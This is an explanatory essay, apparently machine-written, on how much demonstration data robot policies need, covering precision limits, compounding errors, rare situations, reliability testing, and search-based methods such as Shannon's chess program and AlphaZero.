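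By that comparison, the disadvantage of an unfamiliar home had almost disappeared after about 100 training locations. The policy trained in the test homes also made mistakes, so nearly matching it doesn't mean the robot nearly always succeeded.

### Precision

The cost of data also depends on how exact the movement has to be. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained diffusion policies in simulation to push a square peg into a square hole. They varied the clearance P between peg and hole from 10 millimetres down to 4, and estimated the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate. Their results fit

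log N = m/(P − c) + n,

where m, n and c are constants. As the clearance approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows faster still because the fraction determines its logarithm. In the fitted curves, doubling the number of demonstrations removes about 39% of failures at a clearance of 10 millimetres but only 12% at 4 millimetres.

The formula therefore contains a limit, c, that no amount of data can overcome. It was 2.35 millimetres with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and 3.85 millimetres with the fixed camera alone. The number of possible images can't explain this limit, because the wrist camera squares that number yet allows finer work by adding a close view of the hole.

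Cleaner demonstrations also lowered the limit. The original demonstrations came from a computer program that paused at the hole to realign the peg and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. A second program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. Xu and colleagues trained a policy on only the second program's successful attempts, and it had a limit of 1.27 millimetres. They think the realigning movements had made it unclear which action should follow a given image.

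All of these results come from simulation, and the values of c lie below the smallest clearance tested. Comparing these values shows which changes make a system more precise, but nobody has confirmed that the policies would fail completely at those clearances.

### What web images contribute

The figure of 1,600 demonstrations does not include the images used to pretrain the policies' image encoder. Lin, Hu and colleagues started with DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of images without any robot actions. To measure its contribution, they varied how they trained the encoder for the pouring task, using the same demonstrations from 32 rooms.

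| Image encoder | Score in new rooms with new objects |
|---|---|
| Starts from DINOv2, all parameters adjusted | 0.90 |
| Starts from DINOv2, limited adjustment | 0.72 |
| Starts from DINOv2, no adjustment | 0.00 |
| Same network, starts from random parameters | 0.03 |

The demonstrations were nearly useless without the earlier images, which didn't help either unless DINOv2 was adjusted to the task. Lin, Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit to DINOv2's ability to represent scene layout and object boundaries. This is evidence against premise 4 of the counting argument, because images without recorded actions helped the policy act correctly on observations outside the demonstrations.

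The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the encoder is large and a smaller network might have learned more from the demonstrations alone. For networks that started from DINOv2, however, the score rose from 0.66 with the smallest encoder to 0.81 and 0.90 with larger ones. Enlarging the part of the policy that generates actions did not help, which suggests that recognising what is in a new room was harder than choosing the movement.

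Gao and colleagues also found that a fixed encoder didn't work. When they used R3M, an encoder trained specifically for robot manipulation, without adjusting it, the policy succeeded in two of 27 cases across three pairs of factors. A policy trained from scratch succeeded in five, and one that had learned from BridgeData V2 succeeded in 15.

### The 100,000-year data gap

If each task needs its own afternoon of recording, a robot that can do almost anything will need a very large number of recordings. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics. His paper *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) compares the data available for robots with the data used to train large vision-language models, which learn from text and images. His estimate has three steps.

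1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.
2. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings, and many robots and operators working in parallel had collected it in under a year.
3. At roughly one year of data per year, matching the vision-language model would take about 100,000 years.

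The result depends on the rate of collection, which has already changed. π0's 10,000 hours of demonstrations amount to 1.1 years. *Physical AI* cites a 2025 blog post in which Generalist AI reported more than 270,000 hours, or 31 years. GEN-1's half a million hours amount to 57 years. If all of those hours count as robot data, the ratio has fallen from 100,000 to about 1,750.

The estimate also assumes that a general-purpose robot needs as many hours of data as a vision-language model, and Goldberg gives no evidence for this. Four people collected the towel and charger datasets in one afternoon. If an afternoon is four hours, each task took eight person-hours, and at that rate 100,000 years would be enough to record about 110 million tasks. Harder tasks would need more data, and 90% success is not enough for many of them. Still, the 100,000-year figure measures how far robot data lags behind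 text and image data rather than how much data robots need.

Goldberg expects data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but he is concerned about how long that will take. He proposes combining learned networks with conventional engineering, such as motion planning, so that robots soon become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while they do it. Ambi's machines have gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. The packages vary, but the task and surroundings change little, so this data probably adds less variety than the same amount from many homes would.

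*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) argues that suitable inductive biases generalise better than more data. Its method uses the way surroundings constrain a movement, as the rails of a drawer do. In many cases, one human demonstration was enough once the robot had added to it by itself. The method works for tasks in which such constraints guide the motion, and someone has to build that assumption into it.

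### Can human video fill the gap?

Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of footage, much of which shows people cooking, folding laundry or handling objects. But a video doesn't include the robot commands that would produce the same result, and he considers current methods for recovering precise finger movements from 2D images too inaccurate.

A robot can learn something from such footage. *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) presents OKAMI, a method that lets a humanoid robot imitate a person from a single video. It estimates how the person moved, converts the movement to the robot's body and adjusts it to where the objects are now. Success rates ranged from 58% for sprinkling salt to 83% for closing a laptop. *From a Single Demonstration* raises a different difficulty: people are so skilled that recordings of them cover only a small part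 of the movements a robot might need to learn about.

In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, doubts that any substitute, including simulation, human video and handheld grippers, can replace data from real robots. Engineers have to decide how each substitute corresponds to the robot, for example which gripper movement matches a movement of the human hand. The substitute helps only where that correspondence holds and the model treats the two kinds of data as alike. A more capable model is better at telling them apart, so it transfers less from one to the other. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but then it loses information it could have used.

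Levine accepts substitute data as a supplement, so the disagreement is about how much real data a robot needs. One reader of his essay objected that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills and can then move on to real opponents. Results from Lin, Hu and colleagues partly support the reader, because their policies learned four tasks entirely from handheld-gripper recordings. But these recordings are a much closer substitute than video of a bare hand, because the robot can carry a similar gripper and camera.

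Levine, like Goldberg, favors data collected by robots doing useful work. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that robots will collect experience and improve from it once they are competent enough to be useful, and that this could begin very soon. Limiting a robot to fewer tasks would let it start earlier. No existing scaling law predicts how quickly such robots would improve. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing laws mostly describe training before deployment or extra computation during a single attempt, not a working robot that keeps learning from one task to the next.

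### Touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, objects to the kind of data rather than the amount. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises plans by Tesla and the humanoid-robot company Figure to train robots on video of people at work. He argues that human dexterity relies on touch, which video doesn't record.

A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

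Brooks adds that the great successes of learning from raw data depended on well-chosen inputs. Speech recognition, for instance, uses sound-processing methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

His objection doesn't depend on the number of possible images. Suppose a robot has to lift opaque cups. Half the cups are full, the others are empty, and the full ones need a firmer grip. If a full cup and an empty one produce the same image, a policy that chooses its grip from that image alone has to guess, and more data of the same kind can't teach it which grip is right.

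But a robot often has other clues. Later frames may show the cup slipping, and the gripper's motors may register its weight. Many tasks don't need touch. When a person steers a robot through a task by watching it, without feeling anything, the demonstration shows that vision was enough for that task. The woman in the match experiment did eventually light the match, which makes the experiment less decisive, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

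Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says current methods can fold towels because the task needs only a simple grip and a precision of one to three centimetres. For tasks that depend on fine forces, Holson says, operators can't give good demonstrations until they get better feedback.

Researchers can work on this problem. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand parallel to a person's own. The person moves both hands together and feels some of the forces at the joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record touch. Like the wrist camera in the peg experiment, these sensors increase the number of possible observations but make the right action easier to determine.

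## Why do small errors and rare situations raise the amount of data needed?

A policy that is right 99% of the time on a demonstrator's observations can still get more than a third of its actions wrong in use, because one mistake can lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't show. Even a policy that makes no mistakes can meet rare situations that are missing from the demonstrations. Both problems depend on how probable a situation is and how serious an error there would be, so they would remain even if the input space were far smaller.

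### One mistake leads to others

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on observations that resulted from the demonstrator's actions, but when the policy runs, its own actions determine what it observes next. If its gripper drifts two centimetres to the left of a cup, the policy gets a view that never occurred when a skilled operator was in control, so no recording shows how to get back.

Suppose a task has T steps, the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and a policy has error rate ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total loss from the policy's errors can grow in proportion to εT², the error rate times the square of the task's length.

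1. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the demonstrator would have done and sees what the demonstrator would have seen. The chance that it makes a mistake at some point is therefore at most εT.
2. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere the data doesn't cover. In the worst case, every later step goes wrong too, which costs at most T.
3. The expected cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT² above the demonstrator's.

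With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT² is 100, which is no guarantee because the task has only 100 steps. A policy that never recovers from a mistake has a 63% chance of making at least one, and on average it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average would be εT, or one wrong step. A robot that chooses 50 actions a second, one at a time, takes 100 steps in two seconds.

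The square reflects how errors can actually accumulate, not a loose proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. By his formula, a program with a 1% error rate when given the correct previous item makes about 29 mistakes over 100 items when it must rely on its own predictions.

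Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data in the situations the policy itself reaches. After training on demonstrations, the policy acts, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. These answers are added to the dataset, the policy is trained again, and the process repeats. The bound on the extra cost becomes uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

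If the expert can correct a mistake immediately, u is about 1 and the bound is one wrong step in 100. If the policy has knocked the cup off the table, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The ε in this bound also differs from the earlier one, because it measures errors in the situations the policy reaches, which may be harder to learn than the demonstrator's. The theory may also require many rounds of labelling.

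Lowering the εT² bound to one wrong step in 100 requires an ε of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The number of examples in the bound that counts policies is proportional to 1/ε, so the earlier figure of 690,000 rises to about 69 million.

### Errors in continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell's bound treats each action as either right or wrong. That suits a video game with a few buttons, but a robot's actions are lists of continuous numbers, and a network almost never outputs exactly the demonstrated ones. Its error rate would be 100% even if every action were very close to the right one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measure how far off the actions are and show that small deviations can grow exponentially.

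A simplified version of the argument uses two possible worlds. Let x be the gripper's deviation from the demonstrated path and u the policy's correction. In world A the next deviation is 1.05x + u, and in world B it is −1.05x + u. A correction of −1.05x removes the deviation in world A but more than doubles it in world B. Whatever multiple of x the policy uses for u, the deviation grows by at least 5% a step in one of the worlds, so one millimetre becomes at least 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

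A perfect demonstrator never leaves the path, so x is always zero in the recordings, and the recordings look the same in both worlds. Premise 4 of the counting argument is true here because the demonstrations contain no information about the right action just beside the path.

The full theorem covers systems that seem much safer, in which the effects of any disturbance die away by themselves. It applies to "simple" policies, whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, don't depend on earlier states, and have the same randomness everywhere. For some of these systems, whatever method is used to learn a simple policy, the policy's error in use grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, the factor is about 130. If the error on the demonstrator's states halves with every fourfold increase in data, offsetting this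 growth takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

If the system doesn't settle by itself, the factor can be 2^H after H steps for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations. For ten steps, 2^H is more than 1,000.

These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show that pouring water or folding towels is among them. But Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one such system with an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy. During training, the policy's error in use rose while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so a developer who checked only the held-out error would have thought the policy was improving.

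### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices can prevent this growth.

One way to keep small errors from growing is to have the policy predict a chunk of several actions and carry them out without looking again. During the chunk, the policy can't react badly to its own deviation, so the deviation shrinks if the system settles by itself. With long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, the error over the whole task is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrator's states, however long the task is. This guarantee requires the robot to execute the chunks, so predicting a long chunk and using only its first action isn't enough.

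Robot arms often meet the condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the gripper towards each commanded position. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer action chunks greatly increased the success rate. Chunking severely reduced the performance of a simulated running robot that had no such controller.

The other practice is to add random noise to each of the demonstrator's actions before the robot executes it, but record the action the demonstrator intended. The demonstrator then has to correct small deviations, so the recordings include those corrections. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and the rest clean, the error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, even for systems that don't settle by themselves. On the running robot, this worked about as well as DAgger, and nobody had to label the policy's own runs.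 Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy.

The proof for noise assumes that the robot's motion responds smoothly to its actions, which may not hold when a gripper touches a cup. Zhang and colleagues also warn that random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks. Even so, the result suggests collecting demonstrations with added noise, because they contain information about the region beside the path that another thousand perfect demonstrations would leave out. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread out enough.

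Researchers still disagree about why action chunks help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation several steps old. These policies did about as well as policies with chunks. Chunks did reduce compounding error, but making fewer decisions can't be the whole explanation. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to an action and measured how the error changed over time. It didn't consistently shrink, whether the robot finished its chunk or planned again.

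*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied the amount of data. With 100 demonstrations from a program that looked only at the current state, compounding error had a large effect on the best chunk length, and executing four actions at a time worked best. The effect was much weaker with 200, 400 or 1,000 demonstrations. This is some evidence that adding ordinary demonstrations also reduces compounding error, at least in simpler benchmark tasks.

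### How often will something new turn up?

A policy can also reach an unfamiliar situation without making a mistake, because many situations are individually rare but together make up a sizeable share of what a robot meets. According to the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind roughly equals the share of recorded situations whose kind occurred exactly once.

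Suppose a robot has recorded 10,000 episodes, and 300 of them are of a kind that appears only once. An episode picked at random from the 10,000 then has a 3% chance of matching none of the other 9,999. The next episode the robot records is in almost the same position, with 10,000 episodes to match instead of 9,999, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 3%. Over the next 100 episodes, the robot has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one new kind.

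The unseen share can be estimated without a list of the kinds that exist. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the estimate at about 0.61/n for n independent samples, or a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 episodes. The estimate is less useful when the unseen share is very small. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate this share to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every distribution. It may therefore be impossible to tell whether one episode in 10,000 will be new or one in a million.

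The estimate depends on which images count as the same kind. If every pixel must match, practically every recorded image is the only one of its kind, and the next image is almost certain to be new. That is not a problem, just as it wasn't for the networks that read handwritten digits. The counting argument wrongly treats every difference between images as if it called for a different action.

Dividing situations into too few kinds is just as misleading. If all cups count as one kind, the estimate may be 0% even though the robot has never seen a glass cup and can't grasp one. Two situations belong to the same kind when the policy can handle one after learning the other, so the right division depends on the policy's inductive bias as well as on the task. With a better policy, some of the 300 one-offs would count as variations on familiar situations.

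The estimate, like the guarantees from learning theory, covers only situations from the same source as the data. A skilled operator's demonstrations therefore can't be used to estimate how often the policy's own mistakes will lead to new situations.

The unseen share falls more slowly when the tail is heavier. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common kind of situation is proportional to 1/i^β. With β = 2, the unseen share falls roughly as 1/√n, so reducing it from 3% to 0.3% takes 100 times as many episodes, an increase from 10,000 to a million. With β = 1.25, which gives a much heavier tail, the same reduction takes 100,000 times as many, an increase from 10,000 to a billion.

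### Is one sighting enough?

These figures are for encountering each kind of rare situation once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that learning what to do in those situations can take far more data. Both work for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

The analysis covers stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example or small batch. In the model, 90% of the examples are of one common type for which two answers are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. The training data shows one answer at random, so each common example pushes the parameters in a random direction. Each rare example has a single right answer, so it always pushes them the same way.

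After N training steps, a rare example with probability p has appeared about pN times, and the sum of its updates to the network is proportional to pN. The random updates partly cancel, so their sum in the relevant direction grows only as √(N/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal exceeds this noise once N is about 1/(dp²). Learning an example that is ten times rarer therefore requires 100 times as much data.

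This squares the increase in data needed for the long tail. With β = 2, cutting errors tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times, and with β = 1.25 it takes 10^10 times as much.

The post calls this a fundamental information-theoretic limit, but the derivation covers only one training method on a network with a single hidden layer. Each rare example in the model always has the same answer, so a lookup table like the one that grasped cups could learn it from a single occurrence. Engineers can also train a network on its rare examples more often. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that end-to-end learning can still work and that they are criticizing the strategy of simply collecting more data.

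### Three thousand trials without a failure

Even if a policy has learned the rare cases, confirming this takes many trials. A policy with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n independent trials without failing. For p = 0.001, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 trials, so one needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4,750. In general, showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

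Published robot experiments are much smaller than the roughly 3,000 failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy fails less than once in a thousand attempts. π0 put a pen in a holder 30 times out of 30, which only rules out failure rates above about 9.5%. At one minute per trial, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, and showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take nearly six years of continuous testing. If engineers retrain the policy, they can't assume that the old trials still apply.

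### Do working robots supply the missing data?

Robots at work perform such trials all day, and Goldberg and Levine both hope that these robots will collect the data for better policies. In It Can Think, Paxton doubts that most of them will. He argues that useful work usually requires success rates of 97% to 99.9% or more, and that the easiest way to reach them is to restrict the task. Engineers keep the lighting, the parts and their positions constant so that the training data covers nearly everything that can happen. The robot then works reliably, but it rarely collects data that would help with the next task.

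Failures also become scarcer as a robot improves. Paxton gives the example of a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts, whose success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. At 90.2%, 1,000 attempts produce 98 failures to learn from. At 98% they produce 20, and at 99.9% they would produce one. Paxton adds that a deployed robot seldom explores a failure thoroughly, whereas people collecting data on purpose can record many variations of it.

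A large fleet can collect many failures to learn from even if each robot rarely fails. A thousand robots that each do 1,000 jobs a day at 99.9% success produce 1,000 failures a day. If a person takes over after each failure, the recordings show the right action in situations that the policy itself reached, which is the kind of data DAgger uses. Deployment also shows how often each situation occurs, which engineers have to guess when they invent their own test cases.

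This reply works for improving at the same task, but it is a weaker answer to Paxton's point about novelty, since a million failures at inserting nuts teach a robot little about laundry. He makes exceptions for self-driving, where one task is valuable enough to justify endless data, and for homes, which keep producing new situations. Companies such as 1X and Weave Robotics can have a person steer a home robot remotely when it gets stuck, although Paxton considers this a painfully hard way to collect the right data. He expects scale to solve the problem eventually, but that also depends on robot owners sharing what they record. The disagreement is mainly about which deployments produce useful data and how soon.

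### Would separate modules need less data?

If the required failure rate is extremely low, even a large fleet can't directly test whether a car meets it. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue that a car made of separate modules can avoid this problem, but an end-to-end system, a single network that maps camera images to steering and acceleration, can't. A modular system might have one part that detects vehicles by camera, another that detects them by radar, and others that decide how to drive.

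The analysis of the end-to-end system starts from the same arithmetic as the 3,000 trials. Distinguishing a failure rate of ε from one of 2ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer, one would probably see no failures at either rate.

In the modular system, an accident may require several things to go wrong at once. For instance, the camera module misses a vehicle, the radar module misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If these three events are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three happening together is 10^−18. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow some dependence by letting each event be up to c times as likely when the earlier ones have happened. With c = 1.1, the combined probability is at most about 1.3 × 10^−18.

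By their formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three events are enough to establish this bound with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take about 2.3 × 10^18 trials. At ten per second, the examples would take 19 days to collect, and the direct trials would take seven billion years. Each further safeguard with the same failure rate multiplies the number of direct trials by nearly a million but hardly changes the number of examples the formula requires, which is why they call the difference exponential.

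The saving depends on the value of c. If thick fog hides a vehicle from both sensors once in ten million cases, they fail together at least that often, which is 100,000 times as often as two independent one-in-a-million failures would coincide. It is also hard to measure c. Checking that the camera still misses only about one vehicle in a million when the radar has failed requires nearly three million cases of radar failure. If the radar fails once in a million examples, collecting those cases takes almost three trillion examples. Engineers could easily create such cases by covering the radar, but these tests wouldn't include the fog that affects both sensors.

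Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a reason to expect a small c in one case. A car directly ahead is close and easy to see, so the detector should miss it less often than a car at the roadside. This assumption about the road is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the 16 million examples.

Their bound for the whole car has another term, the chance of an accident when every module works correctly. They give the example of a tyre that suddenly explodes and assume such events are rare enough to ignore. But the term also includes every situation in the long tail for which the designers didn't think to build a module. If the chance of such an accident is one in ten million, the 10^−18 is negligible by comparison, and measuring that chance takes as many trials as testing an end-to-end system.

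The argument also supports redundancy more than it supports modules. Two separately trained end-to-end networks, either of which can stop the car, would allow the same multiplication if their failures were nearly independent. Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the 2026 post ends by directing readers to its own solution. This interest doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to want independent evidence for the assumptions. Neither text reports a measurement of c on real roads.

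Modules might also reduce the data needed for training, since people can label what each one should output. Recent theory on models that reason in steps, as language models do, suggests a more modest benefit. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training data shows every intermediate step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps. If the data shows only the final answer, the number of examples grows at most in proportion to the steps, and *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that some problems do require this much. Without the intermediate steps, a hundred-step problem could therefore take about 100 times as many examples, but the growth isn't exponential. Learning the steps can even take more examples than learning only the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025)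 constructs a problem in which the single step takes many examples to learn, while the final answer after two steps is always the same and takes none.

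## Does a searching system need to cover the space, or only to beat people?

A system can beat the best people without covering the space of possible situations. Chess and Go programs have done this after encountering only a tiny fraction of the positions that can occur. But a program that beats professionals in ordinary play can still lose in positions an amateur would handle easily. These programs also rely on exact predictions and a clear score, which robots often lack.

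### The reply in numbered steps

The common reply to the counting argument starts from the fact that people act well on what they see.

1. People choose acceptable actions from images although they have seen almost none of the possible images.
2. So acting well from images doesn't require having seen most of them.
3. A machine succeeds if it does a task at least as well as people do. It doesn't have to be perfect.
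4. A machine that searches, meaning that it generates candidate actions or policies, scores them and keeps the best, has to examine only the promising candidates.
5. So a machine can succeed without covering the input space, provided that it picks and scores candidates at least as well as people do.

Simple arithmetic supports step 1. A 30-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has spent about 175,000 hours seeing. At ten images a second, that is 6.3 × 10^9 images, about a third of the number of frames in GEN-1's half a million hours. So people's skill can't come from having seen more images than any dataset holds.

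Step 2 follows, and it refutes any version of the counting argument in which acting well requires high exact coverage. It doesn't show that a particular machine has whatever lets people act well without that coverage. People start with brains shaped by evolution, and they can feel what they touch. A policy with a worse inductive bias might need far more images than a person does, or might never learn the task from images alone.

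Step 3 replaces the counting argument's standard of perfection with "at least as well as people," which is ambiguous. It can mean fewer failures on average, or no failures in situations that people handle. A machine can meet the first standard and still fail in many situations that people handle.

The counting argument counts observations, but the search in step 4 goes through candidate actions or policies. A robot that searches still has to work out from its images where the cup is. Search lets it compute an action for a situation nobody prepared for, so nobody has to store or demonstrate the answer in advance. For the same reason, Ginsberg advised agents to plan while acting.

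### Hard problems and good-enough answers

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen defends a more general form of the reply. Branwen disputes the argument that AI will change little because of limits on computing time, and considers each of its premises questionable or false. According to that argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to classes of problems that become intractable as they grow, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It would therefore gain only slightly greater rewards, which would make little difference in the long run.

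Proofs that such problems are hard usually apply to methods that must find the exact best answer in every case. An agent in the real world can often accept an approximate answer, use a method that is fast on typical cases, exploit what it knows about its inputs, or change the problem. For example, if a warehouse robot navigates poorly, people can put lines or barcodes on the floor for it to follow.

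Finding the shortest round trip through a list of places is a standard hard problem. With 1,904,711 places, there are about 10^11,000,000 possible routes, which has about thirty times as many digits as the number of possible images from one camera. According to Branwen, by 2007 people had found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. They could do this because a computer can measure the length of any route exactly and improve a route piece by piece.

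Branwen also argues that small advantages matter. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at about 2882 on the Elo scale, and the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. With those ratings, Komodo would be expected to score 94% of the available points against him on average. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. A small disadvantage compounds in the same way for a robot whose error rate at each step is slightly higher than a person's.

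Computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, writes that to defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. They would not need to solve every hard problem quickly.

These points remove a general obstacle, but they don't show that any particular task is feasible. Branwen concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about what people or machines can do, and that anyone who wants to argue that AI has limits needs a much more detailed analysis, including how efficiently it learns from data. For a robot, that means measurements like the counts of rooms and bottles by Lin, Hu and colleagues.

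One of Branwen's examples, quicksort, also shows what an agent gives up by settling for good typical performance. This common method for sorting lists usually needs a few tens of millions of comparisons to sort a million items. In the worst case it needs about 500 billion. Ordinary lists rarely cause the worst case, but an attacker who can choose the list may be able to force it.

### When good solutions are rare

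David Manheim doubts that greater intelligence helps much where good solutions are rare in an exponentially large space. In some Go positions, a strong program uses judgement to find a move that experts had overlooked. But in some chess endgames, programs win by looking up stored results or calculating further ahead, and better judgement helps little. If an important problem is like those endgames, a more intelligent system would still face a space too large to search. Manheim applies this to the design of viruses and nanomachines, and he leaves open which problems are like the Go positions and which are like the endgames.

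The answer depends on whether the searcher can tell when part of a solution is right. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has 10^10 combinations. If it gives no sign until every dial is right, someone who tries combinations a thousand times faster than others can open a lock with only three more dials in the same time. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, ten dials take at most 100 tries and 13 take at most 130.

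In most of Branwen's examples, a partial improvement is visible as soon as someone makes it, as with a lock that clicks. Manheim's doubt applies to silent locks, where partial progress can't be seen. It also applies when a clue exists but the searcher can't use it. The encryption key, for example, can be determined in principle from a few messages, but no practical search can find it.

A robot picking up a cup rarely has to guess blindly, because the distance between gripper and cup shows whether a movement helped. Even random guessing would find a suitable position about once in 6,000 tries on a 100-by-60-centimetre table, if the gripper has to come within half a centimetre of the right spot in both directions. A long task is harder if nothing reveals an early mistake until the end. If each of five independent steps has a one-in-100 chance of success, random attempts complete the whole task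 on average once in 10^10 tries. With a score after each step, the robot can get one step right before trying the next, which reduces the expected number to 500 attempts at single steps.

### Shannon's dictionary

Shannon (1950) made a similar counting argument for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He considered a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every possible position. Such a dictionary is a universal plan for chess, though Schoppers didn't coin that term until nearly forty years later. Shannon estimated that it would need roughly 10^43 entries and dismissed it as unfeasible.

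Calculating every game to its end was no more practical. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by each side gives about 10^3 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10^120. A machine that calculated one complete line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Shannon concluded only that perfect play was impractical. He wanted a program that played skilfully, perhaps as well as a good human player, which he thought ordinary computers could do. He also pointed out a mistake by Edgar Allan Poe, who had argued in the 19th century that a famous chess-playing "automaton" must have a person hidden inside, because it sometimes lost and a real machine would always win. Poe was right about the hidden person, but he assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally.

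Shannon's alternative to the dictionary was a formula that estimates how good a position is. It counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, then makes small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of available moves. If White is a rook ahead and has ten more legal moves than Black, all else equal, the formula gives 5 + 10 × 0.1 = 6. A few such terms give an estimate for all 10^43 positions, but the estimate is often wrong, especially in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

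The program looks a few moves ahead, applies the formula to the positions it reaches, and assumes each side picks its best move. Looking at every line for three moves by each side would take about 10^9 evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one evaluation per microsecond. Shannon therefore proposed following only the forceful or otherwise promising moves, as people do. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

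In Shannon's design, a programmer had to write the rules for choosing promising moves. Shannon thought the program's main weakness was that it could not learn from its mistakes, and none of the fixes he had considered seemed very practical.

### How AlphaZero gets by without a dictionary

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, trains a network to take a position and output a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches by repeating a short routine.

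1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions in earlier repetitions, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined in this search.
2. The network estimates who will win from there, so the program doesn't have to play the game out.
3. The program uses this estimate to update its view of every move on the path.

Each repetition is called a visit. After a set number of visits, the program plays the move that has come out best. The move probabilities keep the search narrow. Looking ten turns ahead takes 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, lines of play if the program considers all 30 legal moves at each turn, but only 59,049 if it considers three.

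*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains how KataGo, a Go program of the same type, trains its network. The program plays against itself and uses the search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the moves the search preferred and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games. The adjusted network guides better searches, which produce better games to train on, and the loop repeats without a person having to supply correct moves.

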